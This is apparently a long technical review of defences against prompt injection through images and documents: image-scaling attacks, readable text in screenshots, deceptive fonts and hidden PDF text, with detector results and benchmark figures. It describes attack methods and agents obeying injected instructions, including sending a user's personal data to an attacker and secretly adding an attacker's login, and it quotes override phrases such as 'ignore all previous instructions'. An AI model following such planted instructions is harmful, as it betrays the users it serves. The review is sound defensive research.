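A defender who knows the resizing method and the output size also knows which pixels an attacker has to change, an advantage defenders lack with adversarial perturbations. Operators may not know these settings for a closed model, but Xiao and colleagues and Trail of Bits both worked them out by sending test images, and an operator could presumably do the same.

Kim, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Decamouflage*, combined three tests and raised an alarm when at least two of them did:

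- **Shrink and re-enlarge.** The software shrinks the image as the model's software would, enlarges the result to the original size and compares it with the original. A clean photograph comes back slightly blurred, while an attack image comes back as the hidden picture. One measure of the difference is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between pixels. It averaged 219 for clean images, equivalent to a typical difference of 15 grey levels. The alarm threshold was 1,715, or about 41 grey levels.
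- **Compare with a filtered copy.** A minimum filter replaces each small block with its darkest pixel. This tends to expose the hidden picture, so the filtered copy of an attack image differs more from the original.
- **Count peaks in the spectrum.** The changed pixels form a regular grid, which produces extra bright points in the image's Fourier spectrum. The test flags any image with more than one.

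They set the thresholds on 1,000 clean and 1,000 attack images from one collection and tested them on as many from another, Caltech 256.

| Test | Accuracy | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink and re-enlarge (MSE) | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Minimum filter (structural similarity) | 99.3% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Spectrum peaks | 98.9% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| All three, by majority | 99.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

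Structural similarity compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small areas. When Kim and colleagues set the thresholds from clean images alone, the combined detector was still 99.8% accurate, with 0.1% false alarms. It took less than 174 milliseconds per image on an ordinary desktop processor.

These are very good results, but in a broader comparison, only the method that shrinks and re-enlarges the image and measures the change by mean squared error (MSE) stayed close to its earlier accuracy, and only when the attack replaced the whole picture. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023), which made this comparison, used 585 clean ImageNet photographs and 585 attack images for each combination of library and scaling method. It used half of these images to set thresholds for a 1% false positive rate and the other half for testing.

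In their own spectrum tests, they calculate where an attack's peaks must be instead of counting every peak. When software shrinks 896 pixels to 224, the changed pixels repeat every 4 pixels, or 224 times across the image, so peaks should appear at 224 cycles and its multiple, 448. One test measures the spectrum's strength at the expected positions, and another measures the distance from each position to the strongest nearby peak. They also replaced the minimum filter with a repair filter, which changes only the pixels that the resizing method would use and fills them in from their neighbours.

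The table shows average accuracy, where random guessing would score 50%. In the "small area" attacks, the shrunken picture differed from the original only in a black square of 225 pixels, less than half a percent of the image.

| Test | Whole picture replaced | Small area changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strength at expected peaks | 99.9% | 89.8% |
| Distance from expected peaks | 100.0% | 81.0% |
| Repair filter, whole image | 99.8% | 50.2% |
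| Repair filter, patch by patch | 96.5% | 76.4% |
| Shrink and re-enlarge (MSE) | 98.5% | 49.7% |
| Minimum filter (structural similarity) | 85.2% | 49.8% |
| Decamouflage's peak count | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The last row contradicts the result of Kim and colleagues, whose peak count was 98.9% accurate. In this comparison, the peak count missed every attack and raised no false alarms. With a threshold fitted to the new data, its accuracy reached 76.7%. The 2023 study points out that clean photographs, such as those of a car's radiator grille, can also have several peaks, but that would explain false alarms rather than missed attacks. A difference in how the two teams implemented the test seems at least as likely an explanation.

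A hidden instruction to an agent would cover more of the picture than the black square but less than all of it, so detection accuracy probably falls between the two columns. No published study appears to have run these tests on images like those Trail of Bits made.

### Attackers who know the test

The spectrum tests were the most accurate against ordinary attacks but failed against images designed to pass them. When the attack replaced the whole picture, the accuracy of the peak-strength test fell from 99.9% to 63%, but about 16% of the attacks stopped working and the images lost brightness and contrast. When the attack replaced only a small area, accuracy fell from 87% to 49% and the attacks worked as often as before. The peak-distance test did even worse. Its accuracy fell to 50% on whole-picture attacks, almost all of which still worked, and to 33% on small-area attacks. The test set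 apparently contained two attack images for every clean one, so 33% probably means that the test missed nearly every attack.

Quiring and colleagues argue that shrinking and re-enlarging an image is much harder to evade. If the shrunken image shows a wolf, so does the enlarged copy, which therefore can't match the sheep in the original. The argument is convincing for whole-picture attacks, although they didn't test it with an adaptive attack. Their case for the repair filter relies on experiments from 2020, in which attackers could defeat the filter only by leaving traces that most people noticed.

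They therefore recommend combining the two approaches. A majority vote of four tests caught 73% of ordinary small-area attacks with no false alarms. But the robust tests miss small changes unless they work patch by patch, and an attacker might be able to spread a change over several patches.

*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) combined image scaling with adversarial perturbations and developed ways around the 2020 defences. The 2023 study excluded this attack because it depends on the target model, so the detectors' performance against it is unknown.

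### Tests on VLMs

*Chameleon* (2025) repeatedly adjusts an image based on a VLM's answers. It reports success in 84.5% of attempts across different shrink factors, compared with 32.1% for fixed images, but leaves detection to future work.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of a detector in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. In their attack, an image generator works the shapes of letters into a textured scene, such as foliage or woven fabric, so that a VLM reads them only after the image is shrunk from 512 × 512 pixels. The attack doesn't rely on a few heavily weighted pixels. The researchers tested 300 such images on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash. The text was readable only in the shrunken version for 58.8% of images at 64 × 64 pixels, 17.7% at 128 × 128, and 5.6% at 336 × 336. Few current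 systems shrink images as far as 64 × 64. Reading the text also rarely led to action. Two web agents took harmful actions in about 4% of trials, compared with about 2% for baseline images.

In a separate test on Qwen2.5-VL, safer resizing with area scaling didn't help. The attack worked 67% of the time, compared with 68% without a defence. Median filtering, blurring and JPEG compression made no real difference either, probably because the letters are large, coarse shapes, which averaging preserves. These images also have no grid of changed pixels, so the spectrum tests would have no obvious pattern to detect.

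Zhao and colleagues' detector, ScaleGuard, compares the text a VLM reads in an image at different sizes. It creates one view at 512 pixels and nine smaller ones, using three resizing methods at each of three sizes, and rejects the image if text absent from the large view appears consistently in the small ones.

| | Ordinary attack | Attacker who knew the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attack images | 70 | 40 |
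| Success without ScaleGuard | 61.4% | 42.5% |
| Success with ScaleGuard | 24.3% | 15.0% |
| Attack images rejected | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Clean images rejected | 0 of 70 | 0 of 40 |

ScaleGuard stopped 26 of the 43 ordinary attacks that would have worked, and 11 of the 17 adaptive ones, so the lower rejection rate in the second column doesn't show that the attacker learned to evade it. The attacker adapted for only one round, and this may mainly have weakened the attack. With only 70 clean images, a detector with a false positive rate of 4% could still flag none. Each check requires ten readings by a VLM, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how long that takes.

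### Preventing the change

Preventing attacks that exploit ignored pixels, by shrinking images with area scaling, is probably more worthwhile than detecting them. Quiring and colleagues designed attacks against area scaling that always produced the target picture after shrinking, but these overwrote so much of the original that the hidden picture was visible in every full-size image. However, area scaling can blur detail and leave faint remnants of an ordinary attack, which sometimes caused the classifier to mislabel the picture.

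The repair filter removes the changed pixels before resizing. With the median version, the classifier recovered the original label for at least 99.6% of attack images and kept its label for about 99% of clean ones. The filter took roughly a tenth as long to run as the classifier, which is an older and much smaller network than a VLM.

Prevention doesn't reveal attempted attacks, so an operator who wants to block a sender or search an archive for attack images still needs a detector.

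Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads so that images don't need to be shrunk, and advises against relying on a particular resizing method. If a system does shrink images, it should show the user the version that the model receives, even in command-line tools. This preview works for someone who uploads one picture to a chatbot, but not for an agent that processes email overnight. The operator of such an agent could use area scaling to shrink every image to a size the model accepts unchanged, then run any other checks, including OCR, on the resized file. Trail of Bits considers it more important that text in an image can never trigger a sensitive action without the user's confirmation. This safeguard would also limit the damage from instructions that are visible at every size.

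## Readable instructions inside pictures and screenshots

An attacker doesn't need hidden pixels if the agent obeys readable text, which can appear on a sign, in an advertisement or in a comment under a news article. Researchers call this typographic injection, or screenshot injection when the text is on a page that the agent views. The image can be authentic, such as an unedited photograph of a sign, leaving no trace of editing for forensic tools to find.

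The remaining checks are what the words mean and whether their author has any authority over the agent. The image can't establish that authority. A text-only agent's software at least has a record of which strings came from the user and which from a website. For a screenshot, it records only that the picture came from the screen, not which words came from the site's owner and which from a stranger.

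### How often agents obey

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) contains 306 test cases built on copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email client. In each case, the user gives the agent a harmless task, such as summarizing the day's news, and the page shows an attacker's instruction to leak private data, do something unauthorized, or both. The instruction appears in a pop-up on the first three services and in a message or email on the other two. Three language models voted on whether the agent had completed the attacker's task, and the results matched human labels 95% of the time.

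The table shows how often four of the eight agents completed the attacker's task. Computer-use agents control a whole machine, while browser agents work only on the web.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Browser, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| Browser, GPT-5 | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |
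| Browser, DeepSeek-V3 | 79.0% | 75.4% | 82.5% | 70.0% | 41.7% |

Cao and colleagues attribute the computer-use agents' lower rates to Anthropic's built-in defences. That may be part of the reason, but on Messenger the same model did worse with those defences than without them. The two kinds of agent also faced different test cases, and the browser agents could read the page's HTML source, which contained the instruction as text. DeepSeek-V3 accepts only text, so it must have received the instruction that way. The computer-use results are therefore better evidence about instructions in images.

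Newer models resist ordinary injections much better. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 32,187 injections from live websites that a commercial browser agent had visited. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, followed injections from the benchmark in 0.5% to 4.0% of 1,024 tasks. When an automated attacker could revise each injection over up to 64 attempts, the rate rose to 31% for Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% for the other five. Two of the seven models accept only text, so these results don't isolate injections in images either.

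In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026), six models generally followed an instruction less often when it was part of a page image than when it arrived as text. But this protection varied with the model and the kind of instruction, and a small search for better attacks removed much of it for some models. The models sometimes transcribed a command correctly without following it, so misreading can't fully explain the difference.

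### Reading the text and judging it

The obvious way to screen for readable instructions is to read them with OCR. Suppose a user asks an agent to enter the total of a scanned invoice in an accounting system. A scanner would check the invoice in four steps:

1. **Find the text.** The software marks the areas of the image that look like writing.
2. **Transcribe it.** Each area becomes a string of characters.
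3. **Separate instructions from content.** The total is content. "Payment due within 30 days" is an instruction, and so is a line telling software to change the supplier's bank details.
4. **Compare the instructions with the user's task.** A supplier is entitled to set a payment deadline, and it belongs on an invoice. Nobody asked the agent to change bank details, so the scanner raises an alarm.

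The first two steps depend on the shapes of the letters, and the last two depend on what the words mean. If the software misses a line in the first step, the later steps can't recover it.

### Instructions that OCR misses

Many OCR programs begin by converting the image to black and white. If the letters have a pixel value of 192 and the background 200, both may turn white, which erases the text. A VLM receives the original values and may still read the text.

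Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, tested faint lettering on 500 photographs of cats and dogs. LLaVA-NeXT-72B, an open model, chose the animal's breed from four options and was right for 91.0% of the clean photographs. The lettering was an instruction to give a particular wrong answer. When the letters differed from the original pixels by at most 8 grey levels, the model gave that answer for up to 37.6% of the photographs. The figure rose to 65.4% at 16 grey levels and 76.6% at 32. Adversarial perturbations computed on a smaller model, or on the image encoder that the two models share, produced the intended wrong answer for at most 12.6% of the photographs.

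Zhu didn't test whether OCR could find the letters, and naming a breed is a much simpler task than most agents perform. The result still suggests that attackers may have more success with words than with noise against a large model whose internals take too much computing power to work with. Every model Zhu tried could read bold text in a picture, but only the larger ones followed it, so a more capable model may be more vulnerable to this attack.

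Steganalysis could easily miss faint letters added to a photograph, because evenly shaded strokes change the residuals only near their outlines.

In July 2026, the AI security company DeepKeep reported InkJect, an attack on current coding models that also exploits the gap between OCR and VLMs. The attacker places the instruction in an image in a public code repository, where a model finds it while working for a user. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) describes a test in which a developer asked for a basic information page. The model also added a login system with administrator credentials for the attacker, and gave the developer no sign of it.

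DeepKeep tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 with nearly invisible text and distorted text. The distorted text defeated OCR-based scanning, but the models could still read it. In *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) writes that all four models obeyed both kinds, although they would have refused the same commands as plain text. Davison writes that success rates varied between models. Both accounts can be true if every model complied at least once, but neither writer gives a success rate or the number of trials. InkJect therefore shows that the attack is possible on these models, but its reliability can't be judged from these accounts.

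Using a VLM as the scanner should close much of this gap, since one VLM can probably read what another can if both receive the image at the same size.

Some instructions contain no text. In *Securing Agentic AI*, NVIDIA's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, shows a model pictures of a printer, a waving person and a globe. The model interprets them as "print hello world" and writes the program. Other sequences of pictures lead models to read or delete a file. An OCR scanner would correctly find no words in these images. NVIDIA gives no success rates, so it's hard to say how often an agent busy with another task would follow instructions given in pictures. The red team recommends checking what the model is about to do and asking for confirmation before sensitive actions, instead of relying on input filters.

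### Separating instructions from content

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 1,724 attacked screenshots, including some from VPI-Bench, and 722 harmless ones. One detector prompted GPT-4o to classify each image as malicious or not. Another, JailGuard, gives a model altered copies of an image and compares its answers. The table shows the share of screenshots each detector flagged.

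| Screenshots | What the attacker adds | GPT-4o | JailGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPI-Bench | Pop-ups, emails and messages | 93.8% | 8.3% |
| WASP | Forum posts and issue reports | 92.9% | 3.6% |
| EIA | Nearly transparent page elements | 77.6% | 5.6% |
| Pop-up | Pop-ups that ask for a click | 75.5% | 8.3% |
| WebInject | Adversarial perturbation of the page | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| VWA-Adv | Adversarial perturbation of a product picture | 0.0% | 3.5% |
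| Harmless | Nothing | 0.3% | 5.0% |

GPT-4o caught most of the attacks that contained words and none of the perturbations. It also caught about three quarters of the pop-up attacks, while the best single text detector, working from their wording, caught 1%. A scanner that keeps only the text from a screenshot loses the visual evidence that a strange box is covering the page.

Detection also depends on wording. When the researchers rewrote the WASP posts to remove explicit instructions but keep the same aim, PromptArmor, which uses GPT-4o to judge text, caught 36% of them, down from 70%.

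GPT-4o's false positive rate of 0.3% looks excellent, but it depends on which harmless pages it was tested on. Chen and colleagues used a harder comparison, in which each attacked page has a twin without the injection. Buttons, help text and other legitimate instructions appear on both. They then asked four smaller general models to classify screenshots of these pages. The best, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught about 83% of the attacks but also flagged 28% of the harmless pages. GPT-5.4 nano flagged only 7% of the harmless pages but caught just 25% of the attacks. (These true positive rates are calculated from the published accuracies and false positive rates.)

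BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector trained on such pairs, caught 93% of the attacks with a false positive rate of 6.1%. At that rate, an agent that opens 50 harmless pages a day would raise about three false alarms. The rate could be lower in ordinary browsing, because automatic filters had already marked most of the test pages as suspicious. But the detector could miss more attacks of other kinds, because its training and test pages come from the same collection, and Liu and colleagues' detectors, when trained on one attack, often did poorly on others.

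The screenshot test didn't include the largest models. On text versions of the pages, GPT-6 Astra had the best F1 of the general models, about 0.91, but it flagged 14% to 15% of the harmless pages.

Chen and colleagues also found that models often follow injections they can detect. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged the page when asked only to classify it. This is a good argument for running the classification separately, even with the same model.

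### Comparing an instruction with the user's task

The last step is hardest when the attacker's instruction resembles what the user asked for. In email tests by Cao and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 97% of cases when the user wanted it to reply to emails, but only 17% when the user wanted a summary. An instruction to send something fits into a task that already involves sending, and it is presumably also harder for a scanner to recognize as out of place.

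Chang and colleagues' defence follows the four steps closely. In the first call, the VLM lists all the text and symbols in the image. In the second, it compares them with the user's request and a set of rules for the setting, then labels them helpful or misleading. In the third, it plans the action, following the image's instruction if it is helpful and the user's if it is not.

The defence was tested on an image-editing agent based on GPT-4o. The helpful instructions were notices that forbade editing, and the misleading ones asked for unsafe edits or a different task. The table gives the share of each kind that influenced the agent's plan, averaged here over seven styles of injection.

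| Defence | Misleading instructions followed | Helpful instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 50.4% |
| OCR program (EasyOCR) | 2.4% | 30.3% |
| Transcription by a VLM | 4.8% | 71.7% |
| Filter that removes every instruction | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Three-call defence | 2.2% | 93.3% |

The three-call defence does far better than the filter, but this was a fairly easy test of judgement because it included only two kinds of helpful notice, a copyright warning and a request not to edit, and the researchers had written rules for each setting. The defence also handled a less standard case in a physical test, where a robot arm raised an alert in response to a handwritten warning that the paint on a toy was wet. Without the defence, the arm moved the toy despite the warning.

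Transcribing the text in an image without judging it can make misleading instructions more effective. When the first call was used alone, their success rate rose from 5.5% to 36.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 11.5% to 29.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Instructions that these models mostly ignored in a picture apparently influenced them more once transcribed into the prompt.

*Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested OCR defences on more recent models. Without a defence, its attack images succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-5.5, 47% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 85% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one defence, GPT-5 mini transcribed the text and left out any injections it found. The main model received this transcript along with the original image, and the rates fell to 38%, 19% and 46%. Adding a warning to ignore instructions that appeared only in the image lowered them further, to 32%, 3% and 16%.

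Combining the full transcript with a "sandwich" prompt, which normally repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, worked about as well or better, with rates of 21%, 6% and 5%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reminding the model whose instructions to follow, rather than from detecting the attack. No defence brought the rate close to zero on all three models.

### Checking whether simplified copies agree

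Another defence tries to detect an instruction without reading it. In *Mitigating Visual Prompt Injection via Image Manipulation and Consensus Evaluation*, Chandwaney and Mukherjee propose making several simplified copies of a screenshot. One technique, posterization, reduces the number of colour levels, and another separates light areas from dark ones at a brightness threshold. The model processes the original and the copies in parallel, and the software raises an alarm or asks the user if the outputs disagree.

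No one seems to have published a measurement of this method. The most similar method that has been tested is JailGuard. In the WAInjectBench comparison, it flagged 8.3% of the VPI-Bench screenshots and 5.0% of the harmless ones, which is hardly better than guessing. But Liu and colleagues ran it with MiniGPT-4, an early open model, and asked only for a description of each image. A current agent's proposed actions might differ much more clearly between copies.

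The method should work best on faint text. With a brightness threshold of 128, letters with a value of 242 and their background of 250 both turn white, so the instruction can influence the agent through the original but not through the copy. The method is also promising for adversarial perturbations. When Chang and colleagues reduced images to 16 levels per colour, the success rate of one perturbation attack on Qwen2.5-VL fell from 94% to 3%. The original and the simplified copy would then usually lead to different actions, which the check is designed to detect.

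Black letters on a white page stay legible in every altered copy of an image. If the model follows them each time, its outputs agree, and the check that compares them misses the attack. OCR would read those letters easily, so the two methods complement each other, but distorted lettering and picture puzzles could evade both.

Harmless screenshots can also cause disagreement. After posterization, a greyed-out button may look active, and a red warning light may look the same as a green one. An agent may also propose different clicks when it processes the same screenshot twice. The operator would have to decide which differences matter, and a check that ignores small ones could miss an attack that changes only one digit in an account number.

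## Comparing what a document shows with what software extracts

Anyone who looks closely can find an instruction that is visible on the page. To avoid this, an attacker can use hidden text, which software extracts from the document but the page never shows. A defender can look for hidden text by using a program to compare the displayed page with the extracted text.

### A quiz with an invisible question

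In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, two versions of an algebra quiz and asked for a complete worked answer sheet for each. Both versions looked the same on the page, with five problems and an optional challenge. The second also had a sixth problem, an ordinary quadratic equation, that was present only in its text layer, the characters that software can extract from the file. Neither assistant added a problem when given the first version, but both solved the sixth problem correctly when given the second.

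Claude noted that the problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and included it "for completeness". Codex wrote that it treated embedded notes to AI systems as content rather than instructions, but solved the problem anyway. Neither assistant complied with the file's other hidden requests, such as one to identify its provider and version.

Howard ran each assistant only once per version, so the experiment can't give a failure rate. But it shows that hidden text can change an agent's work without looking like an attack. A filter that examined only the extracted text might flag the file's other hidden requests, but the sixth problem would look like any other quiz question.

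### How text disappears from the page

The table lists the main published ways of hiding text in a PDF. Most of them also have innocent uses.

| What hides the text | What a person sees | Innocent example |
|---|---|---|
| Colour or transparency | Blank background | The transparent OCR text over a scanned page |
| Size | Nothing, or a thin line | Fine print in a figure |
| Position | Nothing, because the text lies outside the visible area | Notes for the printer beyond the trimmed edge |
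| Another object | A picture or box on top of the text | A passage that someone tried to black out |
| Layers | Nothing while the layer is off | A second language on a map |
| Fonts | Different letters, or blanks | A font with a faulty character table |
| Accessibility text | A picture, or different wording | A description for blind readers |

*Invisible Ink*, a talk for the PDF Association (Wermelinger, 2025), describes another method, in which all the text is visible but the PDF stores its letters in a different order from the one on the page. Software that collects the letters in file order may then extract a different sentence.

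Programs differ in which text they extract from a document. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) reports that pdftotext, a common extraction program, ignores text in layers that are turned off and text outside the page's outer boundary, but that ChatGPT could read both. A detector therefore has to extract all the text that the agent's software does, or it may pass a document without examining text that reaches the agent.

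### Cloaking and deceptive fonts

Search engines had this problem long before AI agents did. *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) describes how websites once used white text on a white background to improve their search ranking. In a related trick called cloaking, a website sends one page to a search engine's crawler and another to human visitors.

*Cloaker Catcher* (2017) detects cloaking by comparing the page a website serves to crawlers with the page it serves to users. A server fetches the page as a crawler would and sends a compact summary of it to an extension in the user's browser, which makes the comparison. The main difficulty is that honest websites also change from one visit to the next. A PDF is easier to check in this respect because the rendered page and the extracted text come from the same unchanging file.

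*PDF Mirage* (Markwood, Shen and colleagues, 2017) showed that a deceptive font can make a PDF display one word while software extracts another. The file stores each character as a code, and the font supplies a drawing, or glyph, for that code. A person sees the glyph, but extraction software usually collects the code.

They used such fonts against three kinds of service that relied on extracted text. An author could steer a paper to a chosen reviewer in a reproduction of the INFOCOM conference's system for assigning papers to reviewers. Copied essays could get a low, natural-looking similarity score from the plagiarism detector Turnitin. They also submitted five well-known papers, altered to display as gibberish, to search engines. Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo returned these files in searches for the hidden text, but the attack failed on Google.

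Running OCR on every page would expose the mismatch, but Markwood and colleagues considered this slow and prone to false alarms in a document of 50,000 to 75,000 characters. They check the fonts instead. Their software lists the characters that the document uses from each embedded font, draws each one once, runs OCR on the drawing and compares the result with the character's code. OCR then has to read only 100 to 2,000 characters. It may misread some legitimate characters, such as the Icelandic letter þ as a p, so the software keeps a list of lookalikes. In small tests on generated files, the font check was faster and more accurate than OCR of the whole document. However, it can't detect white text in an unaltered font.

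Tritium's *Noroboto*, a 2026 article by a maker of legal software, describes a similar check. It draws a test string from the font, reads it with OCR and calculates

*accuracy* = 1 − *d* / *n*

where *d* is the number of single-character corrections needed to turn the OCR result into the expected string, and *n* is the string's length. If a font swaps capital M and D, and each occurs once in a string of 80 characters, the accuracy is 1 − 2/80 = 0.975. Any result below 1 is a warning. The article reports only two test fonts, one honest and one deceptive, so the check's false positive rate is unknown.

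Deceptive fonts still work against language models. In *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used them to hide material that models then passed on to the user. In PDFs, the attack succeeded in 70% of trials with company slogans and 63% with political views. On web pages, the rates were 47% and 20%. They also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with access to a Gmail account. When the hidden instruction was a direct request for personal data from the chat, the model emailed the user's name to the attacker in 50% of trials but never sent a social security or credit card number. With less direct wording, it sent the social security number in 20% of trials and the credit card number in 30%.

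Newer systems have the same weakness. Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) tested deceptive fonts on six platforms and found that most platforms that relied on extracted text were vulnerable, while those using OCR were robust. In Tritium's test, a contract displayed "Maryland" as the state whose law applied, but its text layer contained "Delaware". Every platform answered "Delaware" when given the Word file, and most did so with the PDF. When the whole document extracted as gibberish, the leading models rendered the page and ran OCR instead. They apparently did not do this when the extracted word was wrong but plausible.

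### Manuscripts, résumés and emails

Several studies have found hidden instructions in ordinary documents. In July 2025, *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 preprints on arXiv with hidden instructions to AI reviewers. Ten asked for a positive review, three asked the model to recommend acceptance, two did both, and three outlined in detail which strengths to praise and which minor weaknesses to mention. Lin calls the count a lower bound, since authors could have removed such text before making their papers public.

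Some authors defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin finds this hard to believe, because a trap could use a neutral instruction, and all of these instructions favoured the author. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) made a similar distinction in its *Publication Ethics*, classing hidden prompts intended to obtain a favourable review as misconduct but accepting those meant only to detect AI use. ICML had found "a handful" of hidden prompts among the papers accepted for its 2025 conference.

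The organisers of ICML 2026 hid instructions in the manuscripts. A reviewer's language model that followed them would add telltale phrases to the review. According to Newser's *AI Conference Balks at Nearly 500 Papers for Improper AI Use* (2026), ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of the total, because their authors had broken the rule against using AI to review other people's work.

Estimates of the share of résumés containing hidden text differ about tenfold. ManpowerGroup, a large American staffing company, detects hidden text in roughly 10% of the résumés it scans with AI, or about 100,000 a year, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025). *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026) reports hidden text in at least 1% of résumés, based on a study of about 200,000 by researchers at Duke University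 and elsewhere. The estimates may differ because the study looked for hidden text meant to influence selection, while ManpowerGroup's figure could include hidden text of any kind.

*AIをだます「就活ハック」の手口* (2026), a Japanese summary of the study on ぱふぅ家のホームページ, reports that the detectors flagged 2,030 of 196,682 résumés. More than 90% of these contained no command, only hidden data such as lists of skills, job titles or requirements copied from the advertisement. The share flagged was already 0.6% to 0.8% between 2019 and 2023, so much of this practice is older than current language models and probably began as a way to fool keyword filters. The study didn't examine whether the hidden text helped anyone get a job.

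Attackers have also begun to use hidden text in phishing. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign analysed by the security company Barracuda. The message had a malicious attachment for the recipient and a hidden instruction for the AI assistant that summarized the inbox. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant might present it as urgent. In another case, an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false task to change a supplier's payment details. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was.

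### PhantomLint

Murray developed PhantomLint to detect hidden instructions in PDFs and web pages without having to recognize each way of hiding them. It reports only text that is both suspicious and hidden, because either test alone would raise too many false alarms. Many legitimate documents contain hidden text, and many others, including papers about prompt injection, contain visible instructions to language models.

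The table follows one made-up block of text from a résumé. The first sentence is black and the second is white on white.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Extract the text of the block | My portfolio is available on request. This candidate is well qualified. |
| Flag suspicious text | This candidate is well qualified |
| Render the smallest region that contains the block and run OCR on it | My portfolio is available on request. |
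| List the extracted words that OCR did not find | this, candidate, well, qualified |
| Report the words that are both suspicious and missing | "This candidate", "well qualified" |

If *S* is the set of suspicious words, *T* the extracted words and *O* the words found by OCR, the tool reports

*S* ∩ (*T* − *O*)

and raises an alarm if anything is left. If the second sentence had been black, OCR would have found it, and *T* − *O* would have been empty. The word "is" drops out of the report because it also appears in the visible sentence. For the same reason, the region has to be small. On a whole page, visible text elsewhere might contain all the hidden words, and the tool would find nothing missing.

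To flag suspicious text, PhantomLint moves a window along the block and uses a small language model to compare each passage with ten stored phrases, such as "ignore all previous instructions" and "recommend accepting this paper". The model compares meanings, so a close paraphrase can match too. OCR runs only on blocks that contain a match, which saves time. (As printed, the algorithm stops after the first suspicious block even if nothing in it is hidden, but the tool itself presumably continues.)

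The comparison assumes that OCR reads about as well as a person. PhantomLint's OCR program, Tesseract, could sometimes read letters only one grey level darker than a white background, which nobody would notice on a screen. PhantomLint would have treated those letters as visible, so it blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR. When OCR misses text that a person could read, the result is a false alarm.

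| Test documents | Number | Documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents with hidden prompts | 26 | 26 |
| Real documents with hidden prompts | 113 | 113 |
| Real documents with visible prompts | 6 | 0 |
| Papers accepted for ICML 2025 | 3,257 | 3 |

The synthetic documents covered all nine hiding methods Murray had identified. One method was a deceptive font, but it displayed every character as a blank, so the test didn't include fonts that show a different word. The three flagged ICML papers were all false alarms. OCR had misread non-English letters in two and failed on very small type in the third.

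Three false alarms in 3,257 papers is a very low rate, 0.092%. With so few alarms, the true rate for papers of this kind could plausibly be from about 0.02% to 0.3%. The rate might be higher for the files agents ordinarily handle, because invoices and scans lack the shared template and clean digital text of conference papers.

PhantomLint found no hidden prompts in the accepted ICML papers, although the organisers had found a handful. Authors may well have removed the prompts before the final versions went online, especially as ICML had contacted them, but the tool could also have missed some. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

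PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per ICML paper on a 2021 laptop, or about 62 hours for the whole set. Murray considers this acceptable, and it probably is for a conference, but it may be too slow for someone waiting for an agent to summarize an attachment.

### The limits of a phrase list

The perfect score on real documents is weaker evidence than it looks because of how Murray found them. Murray started with the 17 of Lin's 18 papers that were still online, which Lin had found by searching for phrases such as "give a positive review". Murray then searched Google for similar phrases, including "ignore all previous instructions" and "well qualified candidate". PhantomLint's own list contains the first of these two phrases and a close variant of the second.

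These searches were unlikely to find documents with unusual wording, so the test probably included few of them. The 113 detections are good evidence that the OCR comparison works on real files once the tool has flagged the right passage, but they provide very little evidence of how often the tool would fail to flag an unfamiliar instruction. Some of the prompts were also identical to the default output of a public tool for hiding text in PDFs, so the collection is less varied than its size suggests.

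The quadratic equation in Howard's sixth problem resembles none of the ten phrases, so PhantomLint would probably never run OCR on it. It would probably also skip the word "Delaware" in the contract and most of the hidden skill lists in the résumé study. A longer list of phrases wouldn't help much, because these texts are suspicious only when the page doesn't show them.

An alternative is to compare all the text and report every difference, but OCR errors then become a much bigger problem. If OCR reads 99% of words correctly, a 5,000-word paper produces about 50 false differences, which a person or program has to sort through.

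ぱふぅ家のホームページ describes two other approaches that the résumé researchers tried. One detector looks for suspicious formatting, such as tiny letters or text close to the background colour, and then an AI model judges whether the content is meant to manipulate the selection. The other gives a VLM the page image and the extracted text to compare. A VLM can probably dismiss many trivial OCR differences that a word-by-word comparison would flag, but it has to process the attacker's text to do so. The recruitment service hireEZ uses both detectors, which still produce some false alarms.

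### Legitimate hidden text

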